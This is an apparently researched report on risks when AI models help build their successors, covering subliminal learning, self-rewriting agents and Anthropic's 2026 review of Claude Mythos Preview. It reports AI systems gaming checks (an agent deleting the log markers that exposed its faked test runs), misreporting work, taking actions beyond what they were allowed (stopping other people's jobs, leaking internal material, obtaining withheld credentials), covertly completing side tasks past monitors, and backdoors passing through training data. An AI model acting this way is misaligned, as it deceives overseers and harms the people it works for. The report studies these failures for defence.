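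If the teacher and student start from different points, their matrices differ, and the product of those matrices can point in either direction. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for a network with one set of outputs for its real task and another for the student to copy.

Real training takes thousands of steps, and J changes along the way, so the theorem does not guarantee that the overlap stays positive. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether it does in a small network that reads handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned from labelled digits, and the student learned only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the students read 55% of real digits correctly on average,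 compared with 10% for guessing.

The overlap was positive on 78% of the steps but tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap). When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the students copied the spare outputs as well as before. The training loss therefore would not have shown which students had learned to read digits. A milder remedy was to hold the student close to its starting behaviour early in training, which lowered accuracy only to 49%.

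Zhang and Chen found that, in networks of similar size, transfer grew as the teacher moved away from the shared starting point but declined beyond a certain distance.

### What the data carries

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more concrete explanation for language models. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal activations. They found that a prompt such as "You love cats" works much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher writes. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote those numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Preferences for animals whose vectors had no effect on the original model also did not transfer.

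The link between a trait and particular numbers seems to arise by chance from the model's weights. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to the weights of a model before using it as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. Noise should have weakened the transfer if it depended on meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives.

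Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher model. They trained models on truly random numbers but left out the ones they calculated would push the model away from a chosen animal. This changed the model's favourite animal. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even between models from the same recipe with different random seeds, so no general list of suspicious numbers could work as a filter.

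### Limits and stronger versions

Other groups have reproduced the effect in several open models, but it is uneven. Cloud and colleagues could not transfer a preference for kangaroos or leopards to Qwen2.5. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief and colleagues, 2026) argues that the whole effect depends on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses less compute because it trains a small add-on instead of all the weights.

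Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that this was only partly right. After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, the preference also transferred strongly when all the weights were trained. Repeating a small set of lists many times did not have the same effect. They suggest that learning a simple trait is an easy way to fit a large amount of data, while a small set is easy to memorise. A preference for kangaroos also transferred once they tuned the training, but a preference for leopards still did not transfer reliably.

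A test with a few thousand examples and full training could therefore miss a trait that appears in the real training run. Companies train on far more data than these experiments used, but that data is also far more varied, and nobody has published a measurement at that scale.

A favourite animal is a simple trait. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried harder ones, always with the same base model for teacher and student:

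| Trait | Training data | Original model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts letters correctly | Answers to ordinary instructions | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answers in French if the prompt has a female name | Lists of numbers | 0% | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Cheats in a chess game it cannot win fairly | Lists of numbers | 10.9% | 58.3% | nearly always |

The letter-counting experiment filtered out words about counting and spelling. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions stayed at 26.6% in the basic version of the test. The French rule is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The students never answered in French when the prompt had a male name or no name. In the chess experiment, students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers cheated in at most 7.3% of games.

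The chess cheating and the main French result were easier to transfer because the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry much more information than the tokens it wrote. A company that trains a successor on its own incumbent's output could also use these probabilities. With written tokens alone, transferring the French rule took 4.5 million lists, and its rate peaked at 17%. Feng and colleagues repeated this experiment and found that the backdoor did not transfer when all the student's weights were trained. Dubiński and colleagues present their work as proof that such transfer is possible and do not claim to know how common it is in practice.

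### Between different base models

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the view that unseen transfer requires the teacher and student to share a base model. When Dubiński and colleagues gave the letter-counting teacher's answers to a student from another model family, the student scored 9.5% on letter counting, compared with 9.3% for its control. The student could learn the task, since direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%.

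A preference can still pass between different model families, though. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on a million lists generated by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. Before training, none of the Llama model's 1,000 answers contained "cat". Afterwards, a few per cent did. A Qwen student trained on the same data reached between 57% and 80%, depending on the settings.

Hidden preferences pass between model families more easily through ordinary text. In an experiment called phantom transfer, Draganov and colleagues had a teacher model with a hidden preference, for example for Catholicism, answer everyday instructions. They removed every answer that was flagged as a hint by word filters or by an AI judge given the target preference. Student models from other families still picked up the preference from the remaining answers.

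Feng and colleagues found a likely reason. About one answer in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence", which suggests Catholicism without naming it. A different AI judge rejected about half of those answers but only 2% of the others. In a single run, students that trained on data filtered by this judge named Catholicism about half as often. So at least part of phantom transfer comes from hints that a better filter can find, which does not seem true of transfer through the numbers.

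### Why rebuilding a model proves little

A company might hope to rebuild a successor by an independent route and compare the results, as Wheeler did with compilers. The training data, code and settings would serve as the source, and the weights as the binary.

Training doesn't normally give the same weights twice. It starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Thousands of processors also add numbers in an order that can vary, which slightly changes the total because computers round each sum. These small differences then grow over many steps. In Kitkana and Arora's 100 runs of the same recipe, the student models' accuracy ranged from 26% to 76%.

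With enough effort, a company could get identical weights from two runs by fixing the random choices and the order of the sums, but both runs would use the same data from the incumbent, including any fault in it. Wheeler's test works because T can replace A without changing what the result should be. But if an unrelated model writes the training data instead of the incumbent, the data changes, so the weights should change too. Two sound models can also disagree often, as Yan and colleagues' two equally accurate image networks did.

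A perfect match between the two builds would not rule out a hidden flaw either. Thompson's flaw was in the compiler's binary but not in its source, so comparing the two exposes it. In subliminal learning, the flaw is already in the training data, in a form nobody can read, so both builds would reproduce it and still match.

Wheeler's method still works for ordinary software. If an incumbent model has rewritten part of a compiler that the company uses in training, engineers can check the compiler's binary the same way, provided another compiler can build its source.

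### Weaker checks that are possible

The simplest precaution is to have a model from another family write some of the data, especially the data that shapes the successor's character. Judging by the letter-counting result, this should block most of what depends on a shared base. It does not block hints in ordinary text, and the other model may have different faults or write worse data. A company that can't accept the loss in quality could have the incumbent write the data and a model from the other family judge it. The judge would catch some hints but probably not a signal like the one in the numbers.

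A second training run gives more direct evidence. The company fine-tunes two small pilot students from the successor's base with the same prompts and settings, one on the incumbent's answers and the other on answers by a different writer. Dubiński and colleagues built their letter-counting control this way. If the two students behave differently, the incumbent's data is a likely cause.

Large effects would be obvious. In the chess experiment, the cheating teacher's three students cheated in 50% to 62.5% of games, far more than any control. Small effects are much harder to see because runs vary so much. The accuracy of Kitkana and Arora's students had a standard deviation of about 10.5 percentage points. By the general form of Lehr's rule from the previous section, 16s²/d², finding a 5-point difference would take about 70 runs on each side, which is easy for a digit reader but far too expensive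 for a large language model.

The company can make its pilots more sensitive by using low-rank adapters and as many different examples as it can, since Feng and colleagues found that both strengthen transfer. It should try several ranks, because simple preferences transferred best at rank 1, while the French backdoor transferred best at ranks 3 to 8.

Comparing behaviour takes fewer resources, but the choice of questions limits what it can find. If a student model answers in French 23.5% of the time when a prompt contains a female name, testers who use ten independent prompts with such names have about a 93% chance of seeing at least one French answer. Without female names, they could run a million prompts and find nothing. Direct questions can also miss a trait. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models named "Qwen" as their favourite animal but brought up the teacher's animal in answers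 to everyday questions. Testing for only one expected trait can miss related traits that change with it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports this for 30 favourite colours, which shifted in clusters.

Handover tests usually compare a successor with its incumbent. If the successor has inherited a fault from the incumbent, the two models agree, and testers can mistake the fault for continuity. The comparison needs at least one model that the incumbent did not help to build, and a lineage record would show which models qualify.

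Looking inside the model may reveal a trait that nobody thought to test for. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before and after training on a narrow subject, and could identify the subject with simple tools. According to Hadley and Gultepe, the same approach works on students of subliminal learning. It would be less useful on a finished successor, which differs from its base in many ways. A pilot student differs from its base only because of the data under test, so the company should compare those two models before it starts the full training run.

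## Agents that rewrite themselves and the tests that decide which version survives

Pilot students and activation comparisons can reveal some inherited faults, but they can't show that a successor has none. The strictest possible gate would accept a successor only after a mathematical proof that the change is an improvement, but so far this gate exists only in theory. Existing self-rewriting agents choose between versions by test scores, and their failures show what a test-based gate needs.

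### Proof as a gate

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with one routine that interacts with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and another that searches for proofs. The proof searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what is known about the environment, and the goal, typically to maximize the expected sum of future rewards.

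The searcher tests pairs of a proposed rewrite and a proof. It carries out the rewrite only when it has proved that switching now gives a higher expected total than keeping the present code. Keeping the present code leaves open the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof must also show that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best one available, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

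If the axioms are true, this gate never accepts a change that lowers the expected total. It also rejects every good change it cannot prove is good, and Schmidhuber acknowledges that this holds even with unlimited computing power. In practice it would reject nearly everything. For example, whether a new testing tool helps a coding agent depends on how a language model reacts to the tool, and nobody has axioms for that. The axioms can also be wrong. Similarly, CrowdStrike's validator checked new patterns correctly, but against a definition that had one field too many.

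### Why a system cannot vouch for its equal

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, asked when an agent that acts only on proofs would approve a successor that works the same way. They call agents that would do so "tiling" because the design repeats from one generation to the next.

Suppose the incumbent takes an action only if a formal system T proves that the action is safe, and the successor will follow the same rule. The incumbent does not know which actions the successor will consider. To approve it in advance, the incumbent would have to prove in T, for any claim φ:

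If T proves φ, then φ is true.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, implies that the formal system T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for claims φ that it can already prove. For example, if T could prove that its own proofs of "0 = 1" are reliable, it could also prove that 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent. Similarly, the incumbent can vouch for the successor's proof that "deleting this file is safe" only if it could have proved the claim itself. It therefore can't give general approval to a successor whose job is to settle questions that the incumbent has not settled.

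One way around this is to make each successor weaker. If the incumbent has an extra axiom that T's proofs are reliable, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. That successor can then approve only a successor that uses a still weaker system. A line of agents that starts with ten such axioms, one for the reliability of each system below, can approve only ten handovers. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical methods that avoid this decline, but they regarded the underlying problem as only partly solved.

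Another way around the obstacle is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. It sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties from one generation to the next. These are early results about idealised agents, not language models.

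Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about another system of equal strength. People can still test a successor, and a stronger system can still check a weaker one, but the theorem is a good reason to distrust any plan in which an AI completely guarantees the successor it builds.

### Test scores in place of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with test results. Their system improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the program that supplies its prompts and tools. The agent rewrites only this program, and the model's weights stay the same. Each round has four steps:

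1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few working offspring have a better chance, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks. If the agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

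To save money, the tests come in stages. Every new agent gets 10 tasks, and those that can still edit code get 50 more. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, an agent gets another 140 tasks if it solves over 40% of the first 60 and ranks among the top two. A run of 80 rounds still took about two weeks.

The best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first one. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' new features included a tool that replaces a single passage instead of a whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best. Some of the improvements also helped with a different model. The run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but when Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the first and best agents, the agents scored 19.0% and 59.5%, respectively.

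The Polyglot result also shows how selection inflates a score. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7% of the full benchmark, so its gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. Chance alone gives a score on 50 tasks a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so the highest scorer among dozens of agents has probably been lucky. It may also suit those 50 tasks unusually well. A company that picks the best of many candidates should retest the winner on tasks not used to choose it. The SWE-bench figures come from tasks used during the run, so they may be somewhat too high.

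The archive mattered as much as the tests. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored below their parents, and a rule that kept only improvements would have discarded them. In a comparison run without the archive, the system always built on its latest working version, so a bad rewrite made later progress harder. An archive should therefore accept versions that fall well short of the high standard a company needs for putting one into service.

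### A perfect score for removing the evidence

In another experiment, the system had to fix a fault in the agent itself. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long history to read, it sometimes made up a test run in plain text and reported that all the tests had passed, without calling the testing tool.

To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program add markers to the log whenever the model really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points, for having no imitations in the log and for using tools whenever it called the model. The researchers hid the scoring functions from the agent.

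After 150 rounds, agent 96 had reached a score of 1.67 by reducing the fault. Agent 114 had a perfect 2.0 after only two rewrites in its line, but it had removed the code that wrote the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The detector could then no longer find the imaginary test runs, which continued. Selecting by score would have favored agent 114 over agent 96.

Such cheating was less frequent when the agent could not see the scoring functions, but hiding them was not enough because the detector relied on a log that the agent's own code produced. A gate for an AI-built successor has the same weakness if the incumbent wrote the logging or the test harness, so the evidence has to come from software that neither model can change.

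### Agents that also rewrite the method of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed, handwritten procedure designed for coding in step 2. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too, so an agent can change how it produces its successors. The new system's score for predicting which papers a conference would accept rose from 0 to 0.71, partly because it learned to answer in the required format. An older version that people had adapted to the task by hand scored 0.59, and the difference between the two systems was not statistically significant.

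In a transfer experiment, the researchers froze the improvement procedures that had evolved on paper review and simulated robots, then used them to build graders for olympiad mathematics. After 50 rounds, the median gain was 0.62. The original procedure produced no gain, and transferring only the evolved task-solving code produced a gain of 0.10. Skill at building successors can therefore improve separately from skill at the task, and tests of a successor's own answers would not measure that improvement. When a successor will build the next model, the company should also test what it builds.

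The agents in *Hyperagents* could not change how the system scored them or, in the main experiments, how it chose parents. The paper gives stability and safety as reasons for keeping these parts fixed, but describes first attempts to let agents change parent selection. A similar rule at an AI company would let the deployed model suggest new tests but not alter the release gate.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another approach, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive a version's whole line of descendants is, not just by the version's own score. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew this measure exactly could simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate the measure, and the estimate comes too late for a company that has to approve a version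 before it has any descendants.

### A gate before release or a rollback after it

These systems decide which versions to build on, but none of them measured what happens when a bad version goes into service. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, did so with a simulated two-armed robot that had to put a peg into a hole. Reinforcement learning updated the robot's skills over 13 rounds. In rounds 5, 8 and 11, the researchers replaced the new version with a faulty one, which they made by adding random noise to its weights. They compared three release rules, each in four runs with different random seeds:

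- The first rule accepted every new version.
- The gate tested the candidate and the incumbent on 30 fresh attempts each. It accepted the candidate if its average reward was no more than 10% below the incumbent's.
- The rollback rule accepted every version, then restored the previous one if reward in use fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds.

| Release rule | Faulty versions caught | Average loss of reward in the faulty round | Versions without added noise refused or reversed |
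|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | none | 14.5% | none |
| Gate | 12 of 12 | none | 22.5% |
| Rollback | 9 of 12 | 17.6% | none |

The rollback rule caught all three faults in three runs and none in the fourth, so the average of about 2.2 per run is misleading. In the fourth run, the drops were 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, all within the 15% that the rule tolerates. The rule measures each drop against the median of the previous three rounds. If it had used the mean, the 13.4% drop would have been 19.2%, which is above the limit.

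The gate caught all 12 faults, but the test was easy and the sample small. Qin and colleagues chose the amount of noise so that the faults would clearly exceed the 10% limit, and they say this nearly guaranteed the outcome. Even if the 12 faults were independent, a gate that misses 22% of such faults would still have a 5% chance of catching all 12. The faults came from only four runs, so the real uncertainty is larger.

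The gate probably did better than the rollback rule because it compared two versions side by side under the same conditions, while the rollback rule compared current results with past results that kept changing. The gate's stricter limit doesn't fully explain the difference. The faulty candidates at the gate were 16.0% to 36.4% worse than the incumbent, so a 15% limit would also have stopped them all. A company can give its rollback rule a side-by-side comparison by keeping the incumbent on a small share of traffic after the switch.

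In a separate test with different amounts of noise, the rollback rule never reacted to faults that lowered performance by less than its 15% limit. Such losses can add up. If five successive versions each perform 10% worse than the last and the baseline moves down with them, performance falls by 41% without triggering the rule. The gate can allow the same gradual decline if it compares each candidate only with the latest incumbent, so it should also compare candidates with a fixed older version.

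The gate also rejected 22.5% of the candidates that had no added noise, with the share ranging from none in two runs to half in another. Nobody knows how many of these were real improvements, because ordinary training can also make a version worse. For an AI company, wrongly rejecting a successor means a delay and another round of tests. That is usually better than releasing a faulty one, especially if the successor's work goes into the next model.

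Several features of the simulation make both rules look better than they are. Noise in the weights makes a robot clumsy, which lowers its average reward, but a model with a hidden tendency or a few serious negative flips could keep its average and pass both checks. A simulated robot also starts afresh after each attempt, so nothing needs repair after a rollback, whereas a real robot may have broken the peg and a coding agent may have changed a thousand files. *Governed Capability Evolution*, a companion study also done in simulation, suggests that one kind of test before release is not enough. In that study, isolated tests missed 40% of the regressions, which appeared only in shadow running.

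The same robot system had a safety layer that removed between 98% and 100% of rule violations on five of the six tasks. It did so by cancelling nearly every movement, because a forbidden zone lay in the middle of the robot's workspace. The researchers had counted violations but not how many tasks the robot completed, and with the layer on, it completed none. Agent 114 and this safety layer both met a target by disabling something, and in each case a second measurement would have exposed the problem. A gate that tests whether a successor is safer therefore also needs to check that the model still does useful work.

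### Why an archive must record descent

Tests will sometimes pass a faulty version, and other versions may be built from it before anyone notices. Rolling back therefore requires a record of how the versions descend from one another, as well as the old versions themselves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* describes its archive as a complete lineage of code changes and test results that makes rollback possible.

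Suppose version 1 built versions 2 and 3, version 2 built 4 and 5, and version 4 built 6, which is now in service. Engineers then discover that version 2 contains code that skips failing tests. If the archive holds only files and scores, they might replace version 6 with version 5, which has the next-highest score but also came from version 2 and may have the same fault. If the archive also records which version built which, they can see that they should re-examine versions 4, 5 and 6 and look for a fallback in 1 or 3.

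If the fault affected the tests, the old scores can't be used in that re-examination. Any agent built from agent 114 would start without the markers and would also appear to be cured. Engineers have to repair the tests first and then rerun them on every descendant. Some descendants may be sound because a later rewrite removed the faulty code, and engineers can keep those.

The number of versions that a fault puts in doubt depends on the shape of the family tree. If each new version came from a randomly chosen earlier one, version k of n and its descendants would number n/k on average. A fault that entered at version 10 of 80 would then put about 8 versions in doubt. In a single chain, where each version builds the next, it would affect all 71 versions from the tenth onwards. If the system instead chose parents by score, a fault that raised the score would affect more versions in the branching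 case, because the system would pick the faulty version as a parent more often.

AI companies work more like a chain, with the newest model usually doing most of the work of building the next. A company that wants a clean fallback could maintain a second branch, in which people or an older model do the most important work. This branch would cost money and probably produce a weaker model, but a fault in the main line would not automatically affect that model.

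Influence also passes by other routes than from parent to child. An agent in *Hyperagents* can read the results of every earlier version, and some agents kept notes for later ones. One note recommended combining the critical reasoning of generation 55 with the better balance of generation 64. A version that followed this advice would owe something to both, whichever one was its parent. For language models there are more such routes, including training data that passes on a trait nobody can see in it. A lineage record should therefore list every contribution:

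| What the faulty version did | What to re-examine |
|---|---|
| Wrote code | Every version that contains the code or that the code helped to train or test |
| Wrote training data | Every model trained on the data, and every model trained on those models' output |
| Graded or reviewed other versions | Every version it approved, and promising ones it rejected |
| Left notes or advice | Every version that read them |

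The record has to show what each version used, not only what it had permission to read. If every version could read the whole archive and the log shows only that, engineers who find one fault have to suspect every later version, just as they would without a record.

Engineers should first re-examine the version in service and the versions most likely to replace it. For agents like those in the Darwin Gödel Machine, they can search each descendant's code for the faulty lines. For a trained model, they have to test for the faulty behaviour, and if the tests are inconclusive, they may have to retrain without the suspect data. Until they know which versions inherited the fault, they can treat a version as the last known good one only if it received nothing from the faulty version. That version may be several generations old.

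The rollback has to cover the records as well. In the robot experiment, restoring an old version did not rebuild the history that each skill module used to evaluate its next update. A module could then compare new versions with the score of a withdrawn one. An AI company could make the same mistake by restoring the old model but keeping the faulty successor's results as the standard for the next candidate.

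## Anthropic's review before internal use in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic began requiring a new model to pass a review before its staff could use the model in their agents. For 24 hours it kept an early version of Claude Mythos Preview out of the agents that employees use for coding, while a team looked for signs that the model might act against the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, describes this review and what it missed. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day, sets out the company's wider argument about the model's risk.

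### A day of tests

Before Mythos Preview, staff could use a new model as soon as it had done well enough in the tests Anthropic runs during training, so early versions could work in coding agents that act on the company's systems with little supervision. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic wanted more assurance before letting staff use it. A misaligned model with its skills could have damaged the company's infrastructure.

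During the 24 hours, only a small group of testers had access. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. Among other things, they:

- ran an automated audit, in which one AI model puts the new model through invented situations and another scores its behaviour, and repeated it while suppressing the new model's internal signs of recognising a test
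- measured how well the model could evade safeguards and how much it could work out without writing its reasoning down
- checked whether it did badly on purpose in tests of dangerous skills
- gave it a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents, which is close to shadow running
- tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team combined the results into one recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before lifting the block. Staff got the model on 24 February. Anthropic's account gives no pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how bad the results would have had to be to keep the model from staff.

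Anthropic found no sign that the model had consistent goals of its own that conflicted with the company's. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure, and once told a user about a malicious system prompt instead of obeying it. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It sometimes reported steps it had not carried out, or submitted proofs it had already identified as wrong.

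### What the review missed

Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it stopped every similar job on the system, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. In another, the model posted internal material on a public website against the user's wishes. Early versions also obtained login credentials that the company had withheld, and in rare cases they tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no separate hidden aim. The company admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first gave them to staff.

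The 24-hour review caught none of the most worrying behaviour, partly because that behaviour was rare. In Anthropic's monitoring, attempts to get around restrictions made up less than 0.01% of the model's outputs. The automated audit in the system card has 2,300 sessions, so a behaviour that occurs in one session in 10,000 would have about a 20% chance of appearing in it even once. For attempts at concealment, which Anthropic found in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, the chance would be about 0.2%.

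An audit should do better than these figures because it creates tempting situations instead of sampling ordinary work, but it has to create the right ones. The serious incidents happened in long sessions on networked computers, and the automated auditor has trouble imitating such sessions convincingly. The small group of testers also covered fewer kinds of work than the whole staff would, and the deadline led the team to concentrate on blatant failures. Anthropic concluded that it should have tried the tests on an even earlier version of the model to find problems with the tests.

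Anthropic called the review a coarse check on the most acute risks, but thought it worthwhile and promised to repeat it. That seems right, since the review could have stopped a model that openly tried to steal its own weights. Staged exposure inside the company would have been more useful than a longer review, because another day of short sessions would still include no long ones. After the first day, 50 employees could have used the model for a week on work that is easy to undo, with full monitoring, before everyone else got it. OpenAI introduced reviews between stages later that year.

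Anthropic caught a different fault in February, during training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and piling up disclaimers because a reward for honesty favoured them. The company went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned this, changed the practice environments and retrained it from there, which set training back three days.

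### Attempt and success

A model causes deliberate harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds. Anthropic assessed these separately, which amounts to:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

Anthropic gave judgments such as "moderate confidence" instead of numbers. If the chance of an attempt were 2% and the chance of that attempt succeeding were 10%, the chance of harm would be 0.2%.

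Anthropic had several reasons to think an attempt unlikely. Earlier models from a similar training process had shown no dangerous goals. Monitoring during training had found cheating on tasks, but no sign of an aim beyond them. The audits and weeks of internal use had found no such aim either. Mythos Preview could still have hidden one, so Anthropic also tested how well it keeps secrets. In one test, the model has to complete a secret side task while it reasons at length in writing. It did so unnoticed in about 3.8% of cases, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic concluded, with moderate confidence, that the model was not good enough at secrecy to have hidden a dangerous goal from so many different checks.

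The argument that Mythos Preview would not succeed relies mostly on monitoring. Claude Opus 4.6, the deployed model at the time, reviewed most of what the company's agents did and flagged suspicious work for people to examine. Anthropic knew of gaps in this system, and a METR employee found more during three weeks of testing, but the company thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to find and exploit these gaps.

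It also argued that a model that attacks at all will probably attack more than once, which gives the monitors several chances. Suppose the model has n good opportunities and independently takes each with probability p. The chance that it attacks exactly once is

np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

If a model has n opportunities to attack and independently attacks at each with probability p, the chance of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n, and even then is only about 37% when n is large. The model is therefore more likely to attack never or at least twice than exactly once. If the monitors have an independent 70% chance of catching each attack, they have a 91% chance of catching at least one of two.

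This is a good argument about damage that builds up slowly and people can repair, such as faults in a research tool. It is much weaker when a single successful attempt does lasting harm, and Anthropic accepts that monitoring after the fact is unsuitable in such cases.

The two estimates are also less independent than the formula suggests, because both use the secrecy tests. If the model did badly on those tests on purpose, Anthropic would underestimate both the chance that it has a hidden goal and the chance that it could act on one unnoticed. If each estimate were five times too low, the true risk in the example would be 5% instead of 0.2%. Anthropic thinks deliberate failure is unlikely but cannot rule it out. A training error adds to the doubt, because in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes, the program that awarded the rewards had access to the model's written reasoning. This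 may have taught the model to write reasoning that earns a good score, which would make the reasoning less useful to a monitor.

### Harm that reaches the next model

The risk update covers six ways in which a misaligned Mythos Preview could do serious harm from inside the company. Four of them mainly concern later models or the research meant to make those models safe. For each, Anthropic rated the strength of its reasons for expecting no harm:

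| What the model might do | Reasons to expect no attempt | Reasons to expect an attempt to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Do safety research slightly badly all the time | Moderate: no sign of such an aim. Weak: training rewards good work on similar tasks | Moderate: staff check its work. Weak: monitoring |
| Spoil a few important experiments | Moderate: no sign of such an aim | Moderate: monitoring. Weak: staff check its work |
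| Plant weaknesses in code that later models could use | Moderate: no sign of such an aim | Moderate: monitoring and code review. Moderate: ordinary security tools |
| Tamper with the training data of later models | Moderate: no sign of such an aim | Weak: data checks and monitoring. Weak: better checks in future |

Training data has the weakest protection. Anthropic gives no rating above "weak" to anything that would stop the model from tampering with it, so the company mostly has to trust that the model will not try. Anthropic trusts this because tampering would take more data than a model can produce in one session, and because the model's known fault, ignoring limits to finish a task, gives it no reason to tamper. The assessment leaves out traits that pass on without any misaligned act by the incumbent, as in subliminal learning, because Anthropic expects later safety work to account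 for them.

Staff check Claude's research because Claude often makes mistakes. Anthropic expects that these checks would probably keep deliberate failures by Claude from leading researchers to a fundamentally wrong conclusion about a major project, or from making a particular experiment take more than four times as long. That time limit is lenient for a company that may have only weeks to test a successor. Anthropic also expects this protection to weaken as models become more reliable, since people check reliable work less.

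### Why a better-behaved model got a worse rating

Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date on almost every measure, but also probably the one that posed the greatest risk from misalignment. Anthropic compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs.

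Suppose an older model does something reckless in 10 of every million tasks, and the new one in four. If staff give the new model five times as many unsupervised tasks, the number of reckless acts doubles from 10 to 20. Each one may also do more damage, because the new model is more skilled. If the company compares only the rates in its release test, it will see an improvement. It should therefore multiply the rate by the number of tasks it plans to hand over, and account for the kind of work involved.

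While developing the model, Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, testing and security. It judged that the errors posed no significant danger with this model, but that the same standard of work would not be good enough for much more capable models.

### Continuity with earlier models

Anthropic expected the new model to have no dangerous goals partly because nobody had seen any in earlier models. Opus 4.6 and its predecessors were too poor at secrecy to have hidden such goals through heavy use. The training process therefore seems to produce models without them, and a new model from much the same process probably has none either.

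A large jump in capability weakens the last step. A more capable model can have tendencies that its predecessors lacked the skill to act on, such as planning over long periods. It may also be better at hiding them, so its own clean record is weaker evidence. The jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was bigger than those between previous releases, so Anthropic gave the argument less weight than before, though still some. Anthropic had also deliberately tried to create misaligned models and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce a subtle or consistent form of misalignment. But those experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, which is much less capable than Mythos Preview.

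Continuity can also preserve faults. The error that exposed written reasoning to the reward program also affected the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a deployed model can pass on faults through the training data it writes. When a fault carries over, the argument shows at most that the successor is probably no worse than the model it replaces.

Later ratings relied on comparisons with earlier models. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, kept the previous rating because the model was only slightly more capable than Mythos Preview and behaved similarly. In July, Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5 as very low risk, partly because Fable 5 had that rating and Opus 5 was no more capable overall. Each comparison is reasonable, but small declines could add up over successive models, as they could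 for the robot whose gate compared each version only with the latest one. Anthropic should therefore occasionally repeat the whole assessment without relying on the previous rating.

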